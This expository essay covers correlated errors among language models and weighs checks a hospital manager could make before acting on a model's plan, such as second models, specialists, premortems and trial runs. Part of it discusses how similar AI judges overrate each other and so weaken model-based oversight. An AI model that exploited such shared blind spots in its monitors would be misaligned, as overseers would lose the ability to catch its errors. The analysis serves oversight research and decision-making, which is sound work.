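Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right, so their overall agreement reveals little about their errors. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure that allows for this:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

In its simplest form, c_obs is the share of questions on which two models choose the same option, and c_exp is the share expected from two unrelated models with the same accuracy. If the models are right with probabilities a₁ and a₂ and each question has m options,

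c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (m − 1).

The full version replaces each model's choice with the probabilities it gives to all the options. A value of 0 means the models agree no more than unrelated ones would, and 1 means they always agree.

Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly, and both get the same ten wrong. κ is 0.42 if they choose the same wrong option on all ten, and 0.13 if they choose different wrong options on each. An older measure, based only on whether each answer is right or wrong, gives 0.375 in both cases.

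Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge other models' free-text answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from a small Qwen model and 67% of those from the larger Llama 3.1 70B, although the small Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version of the questions and Llama 51%. The link between similarity and marks remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy, with partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65. A judge will usually accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself. Kim and colleagues also found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, particularly related ones.

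If the manager's second model reviews the first one's plan, its approval is therefore weaker evidence that the plan is sound the more alike the two models are. Models' mistakes also seem to be growing more alike. Goel and colleagues report that the similarity increases with the models' capability, which fits the pattern on the leaderboards.

### Are the questions to blame?

Both teams compare the models with a random choice among the wrong options, but examiners usually try to include a wrong option that looks right. Suppose one of three wrong options attracts 70% of everyone who errs, and the other two attract 15% each. Two people who answer independently and both err would choose the same option 53.5% of the time (0.7² + 0.15² + 0.15²), which is not far below the 60% on HELM.

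To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to know which wrong options people choose on the same questions, and the leaderboards don't include that data. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong options may be closer to the truth than others, which would lead more accurate models to choose them.

Errors in the answer key could also produce some of the pattern. When the key is wrong, two models that both give the true answer are counted as making the same mistake. Suppose the key is wrong on 20 of every 1,000 questions, and all the models give the true answer to those. On the other questions, two weaker models both err on 200 and two stronger models both err on 40, and each pair gives the same wrong answer half of those times. The measured agreement is then 55% for the weaker pair (120 of 220) and 67% for the stronger pair (40 of 60). The stronger models seem to err more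 alike, although their real errors are no more similar.

Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, examined six science questions on which four models had agreed on an answer that was marked wrong. In two of them, the answer was right but worded differently from the key. Six questions are too few to show how much such marking mistakes affect the leaderboards.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well 60 CVs fitted 30 job descriptions, a task with no tempting wrong answers to choose from. The researchers rated some of the CVs by hand and measured each model's error as the difference between its rating and the human one. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, these errors had a correlation of about 0.65. But both differences include the same human rating. If the human rater's errors vary as much as each model's own errors, the correlation will be 0.5 even when the models'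 own errors are unrelated.

Models do make some of the same mistakes, but part of this overlap may come from the tests. This matters when the manager chooses a second adviser. A person may well notice an error that comes from the models' training, but might do no better than another model when a wrong option misleads everyone.

### Twenty employers with twenty models

Kim and colleagues also used the CV ratings to simulate how shared errors affect applicants when many employers rely on models. In the simplest version, every employer has the same vacancy and interviews the top quarter of its own ranking. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75²⁰). If all 20 used the same model, they would interview the same people, and 75% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got no interview.

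Using different models therefore removed much of the problem but far from all of it. (Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, in which case every employer was right to reject them.)

The researchers then let each employer hire one person and checked the results against the human ratings. Employers who all used the same model were the least successful at hiring the best applicants. The most successful group used the latest model from each company. Those models' errors were more alike than those of a random mixture of models, but the models were individually better, which mattered more here.

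Applicants who did get a job were better off when all the employers used one model, because several employers wanted the same few people, who could choose among the offers. Applying to more employers helped less in that market. Someone who applied to 30 employers was about twice as likely to find a job as someone who applied to one, compared with seven times as likely when employers chose at random.

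### Nine models worth two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how shared errors affect a vote among models. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common label counted as the right answer.

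The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the formula for effective votes gives 2.2 votes for the nine models. At that correlation, adding more models could not raise the total above 2.6. Kohli repeated the test on similar sentences, on choosing which of two explanations better fits a story, and on choosing the better of two chatbot replies.

| Task | Effective votes | Majority of nine | Best single model |
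|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first set | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Better explanation | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Better reply | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

Choosing models from different companies made little difference. On the first set of sentences, the average correlation was 0.39 between models from different families and 0.44 between models from the same family. The most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies and had a correlation of 0.60. Telling the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Giving more weight to the more accurate models hardly improved the vote, and removing Gemini raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 percentage points.

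Labels were still more accurate when the models agreed. When all nine models gave the same label, it was right 90.9% of the time, compared with 63.1% for the majority's label when at least one model gave a different one. But if the models had erred independently, almost every unanimous label would have been right. On 51 of the 1,000 pairs, all nine models were wrong, and on 29 of those they all gave the same wrong label.

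### Would nine people do better?

Kohli estimates that ten people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes on the three tasks with human labels, roughly twice as many as the nine models. This probably exaggerates the difference, because Kohli simulated the ten people by drawing ten labels for each item from the hundred available, rather than following ten actual people through the task.

A larger problem is that the answer key comes from the same hundred people. If most of them misread a sentence in the same way, their misreading is scored as correct. The key therefore hides mistakes that most people share, while mistakes that most models share still count. Careless slips also make people look more independent than models, although careless people do not make a good panel. A fairer comparison would track each person's answers to questions whose correct answers do not depend on a vote.

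Kohli also tried to separate shared errors from the effect of difficult questions. He divided the items into three groups by how much the human labels disagreed, then simulated models that erred independently within each group. The simulated panel was right about 94% of the time on the first set of sentences, 22 points more than the real panel. Difficulty measured this way explained only 7% of that gap, or 13.5% with ten groups instead of three.

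But the questions people disagree about are not necessarily the ones models most often get wrong. Suppose a group contains equal numbers of two kinds of item, and people disagree about both kinds equally. Each model errs on 10% of the first kind and 60% of the second, an average of 35%. From that average, the simulation would predict that two models err together on 12.25% of items. If the models err independently within each kind, the true figure is 18.5%. This is Eckhardt and Lee's result about programs that fail on the same difficult inputs, and grouping items by human disagreement does not remove the effect.

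Grouping items by how many *models* fail on them would not settle the question either, because that would explain nearly all of the correlation by definition. But Kohli's data show that the models share difficulties that most people do not have. On the 179 items where at least 80% of the people agreed on a label, the nine models were still worth only 2.7 independent votes. Ambiguous sentences and options that mislead everyone cannot explain most of the shared errors on those items.

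### Five ways to count votes

*Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) tested five rules for counting models' votes to see whether any could find the right answer when the majority is wrong. Five open models from Google, OpenAI and Alibaba answered each question 25 times. The questions had two possible answers and covered general facts, common sense, events after the models' training, and expert knowledge from a test called Humanity's Last Exam.

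Three of the rules were a plain majority, the single most confident reply, and a vote weighted by stated confidence. A fourth gave more weight to replies whose answer the model predicted would be popular. The fifth, known as "surprisingly popular", chooses the answer that gets more votes than predicted.

The usual example of the fifth rule is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Suppose 80% of people say yes and expect 95% of everyone to agree. The other 20% know that the capital is Harrisburg and that most people will get it wrong, so they expect 80% to say yes. On average, people predict that 92% will say yes, but only 80% do. "No" gets 20% of the votes, more than the predicted 8%, so the rule picks "no". The rule works only if a minority know the answer and realise that the others do not.

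None of the five rules was consistently better than a single reply. On future events, all five did about as well as tossing a coin, which is not surprising if none of the models knew anything useful about those events. On the expert questions, the surprisingly popular answer was usually wrong, and choosing the opposite would have been right 80% of the time. But there were only 35 of these questions, and Humanity's Last Exam excludes questions that leading models could already answer, so the result is weak evidence of how often models are wrong on ordinary questions.

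The other three sets had 100 questions each, too few to detect a modest improvement. On general facts, a majority of 25 replies from one OpenAI model was right 79.9% of the time, compared with 74.0% for a single reply, but the margin of error was about 8 points. For three of the other four models, the two scores were within 0.1 points of each other. The results are good evidence against a large and dependable gain from voting on such questions, but they don't rule out a small one. The lay summary of the version for the ICML machine-learning conference, *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, makes the more cautious claim that polling usually does not make answers more truthful.

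### Agreement about nothing

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also tested whether models agree only because they have learned the same facts. They generated 10,000 strings of 32 random characters and told several models to choose A, B, C or D for each one, although no choice was correct.

Some pairs of models still agreed more often than chance would predict. Their agreement reached 0.35 on Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for each model's overall preference for certain letters. If both models used the four letters equally often, a kappa of 0.35 would mean they chose the same letter for 51% of the strings instead of 25%. Something about a particular string must have led both models to the same letter, perhaps a character that resembled one of the options.

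The researchers conclude that models share habits as well as knowledge. The test supports this for some pairs of models, but it does not show how much those habits matter when a question has real content. A manager's question about hospital records gives a model far more information to use than a random string does.

### Where a panel helped

Liu obtained a much better result using several models. Qwen3-235B first wrote 12 solutions to each of 30 problems from the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. The task was then to choose one of the 12 for each problem. Choosing the most frequent answer, a method called self-consistency, gave the right answer on 11 problems. Using Qwen's scores of its own solutions gave the right answer on nine.

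Liu then had DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5 each solve every problem once, without seeing the 12 solutions. The panel chose the solution whose answer the largest number of these models had also reached, and Qwen's most frequent answer broke any ties. The chosen solution was correct on 17 problems, which were all the problems where at least one of the 12 solutions was correct. The table includes three other sets of questions.

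| Questions | Most frequent answer | Qwen's own scores | Panel of four | Best possible choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (30) | 36.7% | 30.0% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Olympiad problems (674) | 65.4% | 62.2% | 72.6% | 79.1% |
| GPQA science questions (198) | 33.3% | 26.3% | 35.9% | 53.0% |
| MMLU-Pro, general knowledge (1,000) | 43.8% | 43.9% | 46.2% | 48.9% |

The improvement on AIME 2024 was six problems. Liu repeated the experiment with DeepSeek writing the solutions, and the improvement was again six. The results on the larger set of olympiad problems make it less likely that the improvement was luck.

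It is less clear how much of the gain came from using different models and how much from using better ones. When the four models answered AIME 2024 directly, their vote was right on 70% of the problems. Removing Qwen or DeepSeek raised this to 77%, while removing Claude or Kimi lowered it to 50%. Asking only Claude or only Kimi might have worked about as well.

Liu tested this by comparing mixed panels with panels of the same size in which one model answered several times. To isolate the effect of variety, Liu averaged the single-model panels' results over the four models, so that both kinds of panel had equally accurate members on average. The mixed panels did 12.5 to 16.7 points better on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems. On AIME 2025 and GPQA, the difference was only between −0.8 and 3.6 points.

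The GPQA scores also look oddly low for such recent models. In Ding's data, the older GPT-4.1 was right on about half of the questions from the same collection. Liu describes the questions as multiple choice, but the examples of wrong answers are numbers and phrases instead of letters, so this test may have differed from the usual one. It would be unwise to rely on those scores.

### How shared wrong answers affect a vote

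Liu also derived a formula for how well a panel should do. It needs three quantities: the models' average accuracy a, the error correlation ρ, and the chance s that a model which errs gives the shared wrong answer. Each question has its own difficulty, represented by the chance p that a model answers it correctly. Across questions, p follows a Beta distribution with mean a and correlation ρ, the same family of curves that described the hospital's risks. If M models answer, the chance that they all give the same wrong answer is

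s^M × E[(1 − p)^M].

The first factor is the chance that the models' wrong answers match, and the second is the chance that all the models are wrong, averaged over the questions.

Suppose four models are each right 70% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.4. All four will be wrong on 9.3% of questions, however many possible answers there are. The table shows how their vote changes with s, with ties decided by chance.

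| Chance that an error is the shared one (s) | Vote is right | All four give the same wrong answer | Unanimous answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 79% | 0.6% | 99% |
| 0.8 | 75% | 3.8% | 92% |
| 1 | 72% | 9.3% | 83% |

The last row describes any question with two options, because there is only one wrong answer. In that case, four models do barely better than one, and a sixth of their unanimous answers are wrong. In the first row, the models are wrong on the same questions as often as in the last row, but their wrong answers never match, so two correct votes are enough to win.

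The number of possible answers explains much of the conflict between the experiments. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested voting on questions with two options, and Kohli on questions with two or three. Liu had the greatest success on competition problems with hundreds of possible answers. The average correlation between different companies' models was 0.47 in Liu's experiment and 0.39 on Kohli's first set of sentences, so a calculation based only on whether answers were right or wrong would have predicted a smaller benefit for Liu's panel.

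The experiments also use different baselines. Kohli compares the panel with its best member, while Liu compares it with repeated answers from one particular model, so both can be right even if one finds that its panel helped and the other doesn't. Liu acknowledges that a vote does not beat the strongest member when the members differ greatly in strength. On one set of programming tasks, for example, the panel was right 90.9% of the time and its best member 93.3%.

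Models that get an open-ended question wrong do not always give different wrong answers. On MATH, a set of easier competition problems, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that when several models erred, they gave the same wrong answer on 53% of the questions. Presumably many of those problems have one mistake that is easy to make. In Liu's science questions, the four genuine cases of unanimous error each came from a common convention or assumption. In one, all four models gave an energy per mole when the answer key gave it per gram. If the manager asks how long the transfer will take, four models could likewise agree on 24 hours because they all left out the time for testing.

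Liu's formula predicted the panel's accuracy to within 3 percentage points on average across seven sets of questions, though it was 10 points too high on AIME 2025. One reason for the overestimate may be that the formula counts every tie as a win for the right answer. In the example with two options, that rule alone would raise the vote's accuracy from 72% to 79%. Estimating a and ρ also takes a few hundred questions with known answers, which the manager doesn't have for moving hospital records.

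### The case for using the best model

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 legal questions with four options each. A majority vote among all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5% by itself, and its lead over each of the other models was statistically significant.

On average, 87% of the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option. The models' vote was still more accurate than 11 of the 15 models and almost 10 points better than the average one. The researchers conclude that voting does not help, but it would have helped someone who did not know which model was best.

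At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. The researchers take this to mean that the group as a whole "knows" the answers, but if 15 people guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁵). A right answer somewhere in the group is only useful if there is a way to recognise it.

The test also has a few flawed questions. Some of the hardest required a document the models had not received, and one had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)". These flaws can account for only a few of the errors, since the strongest models correctly answered most of the questions that divided the group.

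The evidence supports putting the most effort into finding the best model. The panel's best model matched or beat the full panel on all four of Kohli's tasks, and employers in the hiring simulation did best with the latest models. Weaker models added to a strong one can outvote it when it is right.

It is hard to know which model is best before seeing the answers. In Kohli's experiment, Qwen3-32B was the most accurate on the first set of sentences and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the second, although the task was the same. In the Colombian test, the models in second, third and fourth place were too close to rank. A hospital manager has no ranking of models for her particular problem, and the model that scores best on legal questions or mathematics may not be the best adviser on patient records.

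A second model can also help without winning a vote, because its disagreement is a reason to check the answer. Liu's four models agreed on 85% of MATH problems, and those answers were right 99.5% of the time. On the general-knowledge questions, where the models could still choose the same tempting wrong option out of ten, unanimous answers were right only 70% of the time. Liu also tried asking two models first and adding the other two only when the first pair disagreed. This was as accurate as always asking all four, and on MATH problems it needed an average of only 2.2 answers per question.

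Asking one model the same question repeatedly can give better such warnings than asking another company's model. In one of Liu's comparisons on AIME 2024, agreement among one model's repeated answers separated right answers from wrong ones more sharply than agreement among different models did, although the different models together gave more correct answers. Ding's results were less encouraging about using disagreement among a model's own answers as a warning, so how well this works probably depends on the model and the questions.

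### What changes with a list of risks

All these experiments use tasks with a right answer or a human rating, and most combine the models' answers by vote. The manager is making a list of risks, which needs no vote, so she should keep a risk even if only one of four models mentions it. The Colombian figure for how often at least one model was right is closer to her situation than the figure for the majority, provided she can tell a serious risk from an irrelevant one.

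Omissions are also like wrong answers to a question with two options. A list either includes a risk or doesn't, so two models that both leave it out make the same mistake.

None of the experiments discussed here measured how often different models omit the same risk. As a rough illustration, suppose omissions were as correlated as the errors in Liu's experiments, where the average correlation was 0.68 between one model's repeated answers and 0.47 between answers from different companies' models. Suppose also that each list contains seven of the auditor's ten risks on average, and that the chances follow a Beta distribution as before.

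| Lists combined | Risks missed, same model | Risks missed, different companies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 1.1 |

In this illustration, asking models from different companies finds more risks than asking one model repeatedly, but even four of them miss about one risk in ten. The correlations come from mathematics and science questions, and the true figures for risks could be higher or lower. In Song's review experiment, adding a GPT-5.4 review found more planted errors than adding a second Opus review, but GPT-5.4 was also the stronger reviewer.

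Different models' lists of risks are likely to overlap a lot. In Parikh's census, nearly all the replies named the same tree, and most developers train on much of the same public text about changing record systems. Wenger and Kenett, cited by Kim and colleagues, found that different models' answers to creative tasks resemble one another much more than different people's do. A second person might therefore add more new risks than a second model, even if the model's list is longer and better written.

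Combining lists also combines their mistakes. If each of four models adds two risks that do not apply to this hospital, the manager may have eight entries to investigate and reject. Someone who knows the hospital has to do that work, because a risk that only one model mentions could be invented or could be a real risk that the other three missed.

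## Which checks are worth making before an important decision?

Asking another company's model costs the hospital manager almost nothing, while a specialist in record transfers might charge £30,000. To compare such checks, she can estimate what each is worth:

value = L × m × c − k.

Here L is the loss if the plan is missing something decisive, and m is the chance that the model missed something decisive. If it did, c is the chance that the check catches the omission. The check costs k.

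Suppose a failed move would cost £2 million, and there is a 10% chance that the model left out something that would make the move fail. The table compares four cases, assuming that asking a model a question costs nothing. All the figures are invented.

| Check | Chance of catching the omission | Expected loss avoided | Cost | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model again | 10% | £20,000 | – | £20,000 |
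| Another company's model | 35% | £70,000 | – | £70,000 |
| Specialist | 60% | £120,000 | £30,000 | £90,000 |
| Specialist, after the other model | 50% of what remains | £65,000 | £30,000 | £35,000 |

In the last row, the other model has already caught 35% of the omissions, so the chance that one remains has fallen from 10% to 6.5%. The specialist catches only half of the remaining omissions, because an omission that two models share is probably harder to notice than most. He still adds £35,000 after his fee, so the best choice is to ask both the other model and the specialist.

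The manager won't know that m is 10%, but she can work out the value below which the specialist isn't worth his fee. With these figures, that value is 2.5%, or 4.6% if she has asked the other model first.

### Catching what the first model missed

c differs from a checker's general accuracy, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose the first model names seven of the auditor's ten risks. A second model names the same seven and one more, so it catches one of the three that the first model missed. A ward nurse names only five of the ten, but they include all three missed risks.

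Song's review experiment gives a rough idea of realistic values. A second review by Opus 4.6 found 9% of the planted errors that the model's first review had missed, and a review by GPT-5.4 found 31% of them. These figures are provisional and cover all kinds of planted error, not only omissions.

The hospital could make its own estimate from an old project whose problems are now known. The manager would give the first model the original plan, note which problems it missed, and count how many of those each check finds. A dozen missed problems would give only a rough figure, but it would at least measure how well each check catches what the first model misses.

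### Writing a list before reading the model's

The easiest check is for the manager to write down the risks she sees before she opens the chat, so that the model's reply can't limit which risks she looks for, as such replies may have done for INSEAD's MBA students.

Two separate lists also let her estimate how many risks are missing from both. Ecologists estimate fish populations the same way. They mark one catch, release it, and count the marked fish in the next. Suppose she lists four risks and the model lists seven, with three in common. The estimated total is 4 × 7 / 3, or about 9.3. The two lists contain eight different risks, so at least one is probably missing. The method assumes the lists are independent, but people and models both tend to name familiar risks, so the true total is likely higher.

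A model can also be influenced by what it reads first. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) cites work by Lou and Sun in which stronger GPT models' answers kept drifting towards a number in the prompt even when the models were told to ignore it. If the manager wants a fresh estimate of how long the transfer will take, she should leave the earlier estimate out of the new chat, because telling the model to disregard it may not be enough.

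She should also ask about each option separately, without revealing which she prefers. Parikh's results suggest that her model could easily approve both the single weekend and the move by department, in which case she would have learned nothing about which is better. Schaeffer and colleagues' results also give her a reason to try several wordings and combine the answers. These checks take a few minutes, so they are worth doing even if they seldom catch anything.

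### Assuming that the plan has failed

In a premortem, people imagine that a plan has already failed and explain why. The psychologist Gary Klein described the method in *Performing a Project Premortem* (Harvard Business Review, 2007). The leader briefs the team on the plan and announces that it has failed spectacularly. Working alone, each person writes down possible reasons. They then take turns reading out one reason each until all are recorded. The manager uses the list to strengthen the plan. Klein mainly argues that people often keep their doubts to themselves during planning, and that the exercise makes it safe to voice them.

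According to his article, a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington showed that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for it. Collins points out in *The premortem* that the study did not assess whether the reasons were any good. It found that people who treated the event as certain gave about 30% *more* reasons, and the extra reasons are useful only if some of them are real.

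A 2016 experiment by Gallop and Bischoff is better evidence. As Collins describes it, 101 experienced programme managers and engineers worked in teams of four to six on a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo. Each team had 45 minutes to list risks and suggest changes, using either brainstorming or a premortem. The plan came from a real project, so the researchers knew which serious risks the original planners had missed. The premortem teams were better at finding those risks. They also found more risks that a panel of experts, independently assessing the teams' work, considered both creative and plausible.

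This is close to measuring c, because it tests whether a check finds what an earlier plan left out. However, the 101 participants formed only about twenty teams, and a task involving a torpedo is very different from work in a hospital.

Other experiments measured whether a premortem lowers people's confidence in a plan, which is an improvement only if they were too confident to begin with. Veinott and colleagues had 178 students assess a lockdown plan for H1N1 flu, and a premortem lowered their confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons did. *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) also reported a drop among 53 students assessing a plan for a possible security breach. A second experiment with 43 students found no significant difference between doing the exercise alone and in a group, though it was too small to rule one out.

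EFCOG, a group of contractors that run US Department of Energy sites, reviewed 39 premortems from almost eight years at the Savannah River nuclear site and recommended the method. The industry was assessing its own practice, so this review deserves less weight than the torpedo experiment.

### Can a model do the premortem?

The manager could tell the model that the move has failed and ask why. This question may bring out different risks, but the answer still comes from the same model.

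*Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could predict which factual questions a forecast would depend on. The researchers compared the predicted questions with those on which the models' actual forecasts disagreed, for 59 basketball games and 15 other events, such as whether Frontier Airlines would file for bankruptcy. The predicted questions matched the real points of disagreement less often than they would have if the researchers had shuffled the two sets together at random. One of the prompts was a premortem, but the researchers pooled its answers with those from other prompts, so the result doesn't show how well the premortem worked by itself.

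Comparing finished forecasts was more informative. For a typical basketball game, two forecasts disagreed on four distinct points, and nine disagreed on 28. The manager could similarly ask for a recommendation in several fresh chats and look for differing assumptions. If one reply assumes that the laboratory link reconnects automatically and another that someone must reconnect it by hand, she can ask the supplier which is correct.

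If every reply from the model overlooks the patients who arrive on Saturday night, a premortem with the ward staff is more likely to reveal the omission than asking the model again.

### Several answers with probabilities

In Verbalized Sampling, a method from Zhang, Yu and colleagues, the user asks a model for several answers in one reply, with a probability for each. The probabilities may not be necessary. On a set of simple questions, *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared this method with just asking for all the answers, and measured how much of the range of answers each approach covered. The table gives the coverage from up to 50 answers.

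| Request | GPT-4o | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 89.8% | 88.6% |
| All answers, with probabilities | 84.3% | 89.8% |
| The original Verbalized Sampling wording | 68.6% | 79.2% |

If the manager wants a complete list of risks, she can just ask for one. Probabilities are more useful when she is choosing between options, because a model may recommend the same option every time and still give it a probability below 100%.

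Asking a model for several estimates of the same *number* is less dependable. Jhang cites studies in which averaging several guesses from one person improved accuracy, and tests whether something similar works for models. Six model configurations gave either one estimate or five weighted ones. In one test, Jhang told the model that something had happened and then asked how likely it was, so the answer should be close to 100%. Asking for five estimates increased the error of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, by 10.7 percentage points, but reduced Claude Sonnet 5.5's error by 4.2 points.

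Results with random numbers in the prompt were also mixed. Jhang showed models either 1.5 times the true value or the true value divided by 1.5, and described the number as the output of an unrelated random-number generator. With a single estimate, the small model Qwen3-8B gave answers about 2.2 times as large when shown the higher number as when shown the lower one. With five estimates, this ratio fell to 1.3. For gpt-oss-120b, the ratio rose from 1.03 with one estimate to 1.17 with five. Jhang presents these figures as descriptive, not as a formal test.

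A follow-up experiment suggests that the method can do harm because asking models for a weight with each estimate makes the estimates themselves worse. Asking for weights increased the average error on probability problems by about 2.8 points, while using the weights to calculate the average changed that error by only 0.05 points. Asking for them also widened the gap between answers to problems that stated success rates and answers to otherwise identical problems that stated failure rates by 3.9 points.

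If the manager asks for five estimates of the transfer time, she should therefore not assume that their average is better than a single estimate. She would learn more from the supplier's records of how long earlier transfers took.

### Records, tests and base rates

A plan can contain a mistake even when each step looks reasonable. In *SIMMER*, Lu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) had six models write plans for 100 cooking tasks and ran each plan through a simulated kitchen that tracked things the plans didn't mention, such as whether a chopping board had touched raw chicken. Depending on the model, 29% to 56% of the plans contained a hidden failure, such as using that board for the salad. The cook notices nothing wrong at that step and finds out only after someone has eaten the salad. Similarly, the transfer carries on normally when a record is attached to the wrong patient.

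Two kinds of prompt reduced hidden failures. One made the model work out the state of the kitchen before each action, which cut them by up to 72%. The other had the model review its draft against a checklist that covered food safety, appliances and missing steps. With the checklist, the share of plans with hidden failures fell from 56% to 14% for GPT-5.4 and from 29% to 16% for Claude Opus 4.6, but only from 32% to 29% for Gemini 3 Flash. The share of Gemini's plans with an irreversible failure rose from 20% to 24%.

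The results for GPT-5.4 look much better than those in most studies of self-review. One likely reason is that people had written the checklist, so the model didn't have to generate the categories itself. The hospital's specialists could likewise write a checklist for the model to apply. Like a checklist, the simulator is limited by what people include in it, so it detects only the failures that its human-written rules cover.

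A trial transfer on a copy of the records is a more direct test. Suppose one record in 1,000 ends up attached to the wrong patient. Checking 300 randomly chosen records would find at least one such error only 26% of the time (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰), while checking 3,000 would find one 95% of the time. Even if a trial of a few dozen records found no errors, it would be almost useless for ruling out errors this rare.

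The hospital also needs a base rate, meaning how often similar moves have gone wrong. If the supplier has moved 40 comparable hospitals and four had serious trouble, 10% is a sensible starting estimate of the risk. The base rate also affects how seriously to take a warning. Suppose a check flags 90% of flawed plans and 10% of sound ones. If 10% of plans are flawed, a flagged plan has a 50% chance of being flawed. If only 1% are flawed, that chance is 8%, and if 30% are, it is 79%. When Jhang gave models problems with these figures, their direct answers were nearly exact, but the manager still has to get the base rate from records.

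### When a test joins a vote

In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, Shu (2026) measured what happens when a panel of language models gets evidence that doesn't come from a language model. Seven models judged whether each of 3,241 computer programs was correct. Shu then replaced one model's vote with the result of running a fifth of the program's tests.

Replacing one vote out of seven can change the majority only if the vote was 4 to 3. This was true of 16.2% of the programs, and on those the panel's accuracy rose by 11.2 percentage points on average. The gain on one-vote margins was 10.4 points in another set-up with nine judges and 23.3 points in one with harder problems.

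In one case, a program used a short formula to count the whole numbers of a given length that start or end with 1. The formula was right, but a panel of judges rejected it by 4 to 3, and one judge gave a mistaken derivation of its own. The decision was reversed because the program passed the tests.

At least five of the seven judges agreed in 370 of the panel's 569 errors, so one extra vote could not have corrected them. If the manager has three models' approval and treats a failed trial transfer as a fourth opinion, the models will outvote it. She should let the trial overrule them instead. In Shu's experiment, the tests alone were right 87.6% of the time, compared with 82.4% for the panel and 85.6% for the best way of combining the two.

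Replacing a judge with the test helped only on the close votes. The panel's effective number of votes hardly changed, going from 2.61 to 2.57, and someone who looked only at that figure would have concluded that the test was worthless, because the figure measures how closely errors are related across all the programs.

Shu's tests could miss a fault but could never reject a correct program, because they came from the full set of tests that defined the right answer. Most evidence lacks this advantage; a trial transfer, for example, might fail because of a problem with the trial itself. All the tasks were also programming problems, where running a test takes a fraction of a second.

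### Someone who knows the hospital

A person with local knowledge can supply facts that no model has read. Collins retells two of Klein's examples. During a premortem for a military project, a team member who had previously been silent pointed out that the software would run too slowly on the laptops used in the field. In another organisation, a team realised during its premortem that it had too little time to prepare its case before an upcoming corporate review, which nobody had mentioned in a 90-minute kickoff meeting.

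These success stories come from the method's inventor, so they don't show how often it works, but they do illustrate why local knowledge deserves a high value of c. Both facts were familiar to the people involved, and a better model would not have helped unless someone had given it those facts. For the hospital, the clerk who knows that two clinics use the same patient numbers may be worth more than the £30,000 specialist, and an hour of the clerk's time costs very little.

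### False alarms, delay and borrowed opinions

The formula so far counts only what a check catches, but a check can also reject a sound plan. Shu's panel rejected 7.5% of the correct programs when the vote was clear, but 33.7% when one vote decided the result. One judge rejected more than half of all programs, although about 80% were correct.

Most false alarms about a hospital plan would take up an hour or two of someone's time, but some could be much more expensive. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the other model raises a false alarm which delays the move by a month, and that the delay costs £100,000. The expected loss of £30,000 reduces the check's value from £70,000 to £40,000.

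Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who have used premortems in government, warn that participants may also use one to water down a plan or drag out the process by trying to remove every risk. The results may also leak and undermine support for the plan. They therefore held theirs quietly, with a trusted group and no written record. A hospital has good reason to keep a record, since someone must make sure each problem gets fixed, but it could leave out who raised which concern.

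A human reviewer who has already read the model's answer may simply accept its mistakes, as most of Poelitz and colleagues' participants did with the puzzle. If reading the model's plan first lowers the specialist's chance of catching the omission from 60% to 30%, the value of hiring him falls from £90,000 to £30,000, although his fee and expertise are the same. He should therefore get a description of the hospital and the move, and write his own list of risks, before he reads the plan and looks for mistakes in its details. The manager should also ask him which model, if any, he used to write his list.

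### When one model is enough

A check is worth making only if the possible loss is greater than k/(mc), the point at which the check's value is zero. With the earlier figures, this threshold is £500,000 for hiring the specialist. If the time spent consulting another model costs £50, the threshold for that check is about £1,430. One model is enough when less is at stake, as with the wording of a staff notice or the agenda for a meeting.

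One model may also be enough if the hospital can easily reverse the decision. Suppose it first moves one small clinic and keeps the old system ready, so that a decisive omission would cost £100,000 instead of £2 million. At this stage the specialist would prevent an expected loss of only £6,000, far less than his fee. The trial might also reveal the omission. But the hospital can return to the old system only if it notices the problem in time, and mismatched records could remain hidden for months, so it would still have to check the clinic's records before moving the next department.

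When a quick test can show whether an answer is right, it is usually a better use of time than a second opinion. For example, a formula that adds up staff hours is easy to try on last month's figures. The test has to cover the cases that matter, though, and a model that left an unusual case out of the formula may also leave it out of the tests it suggests.

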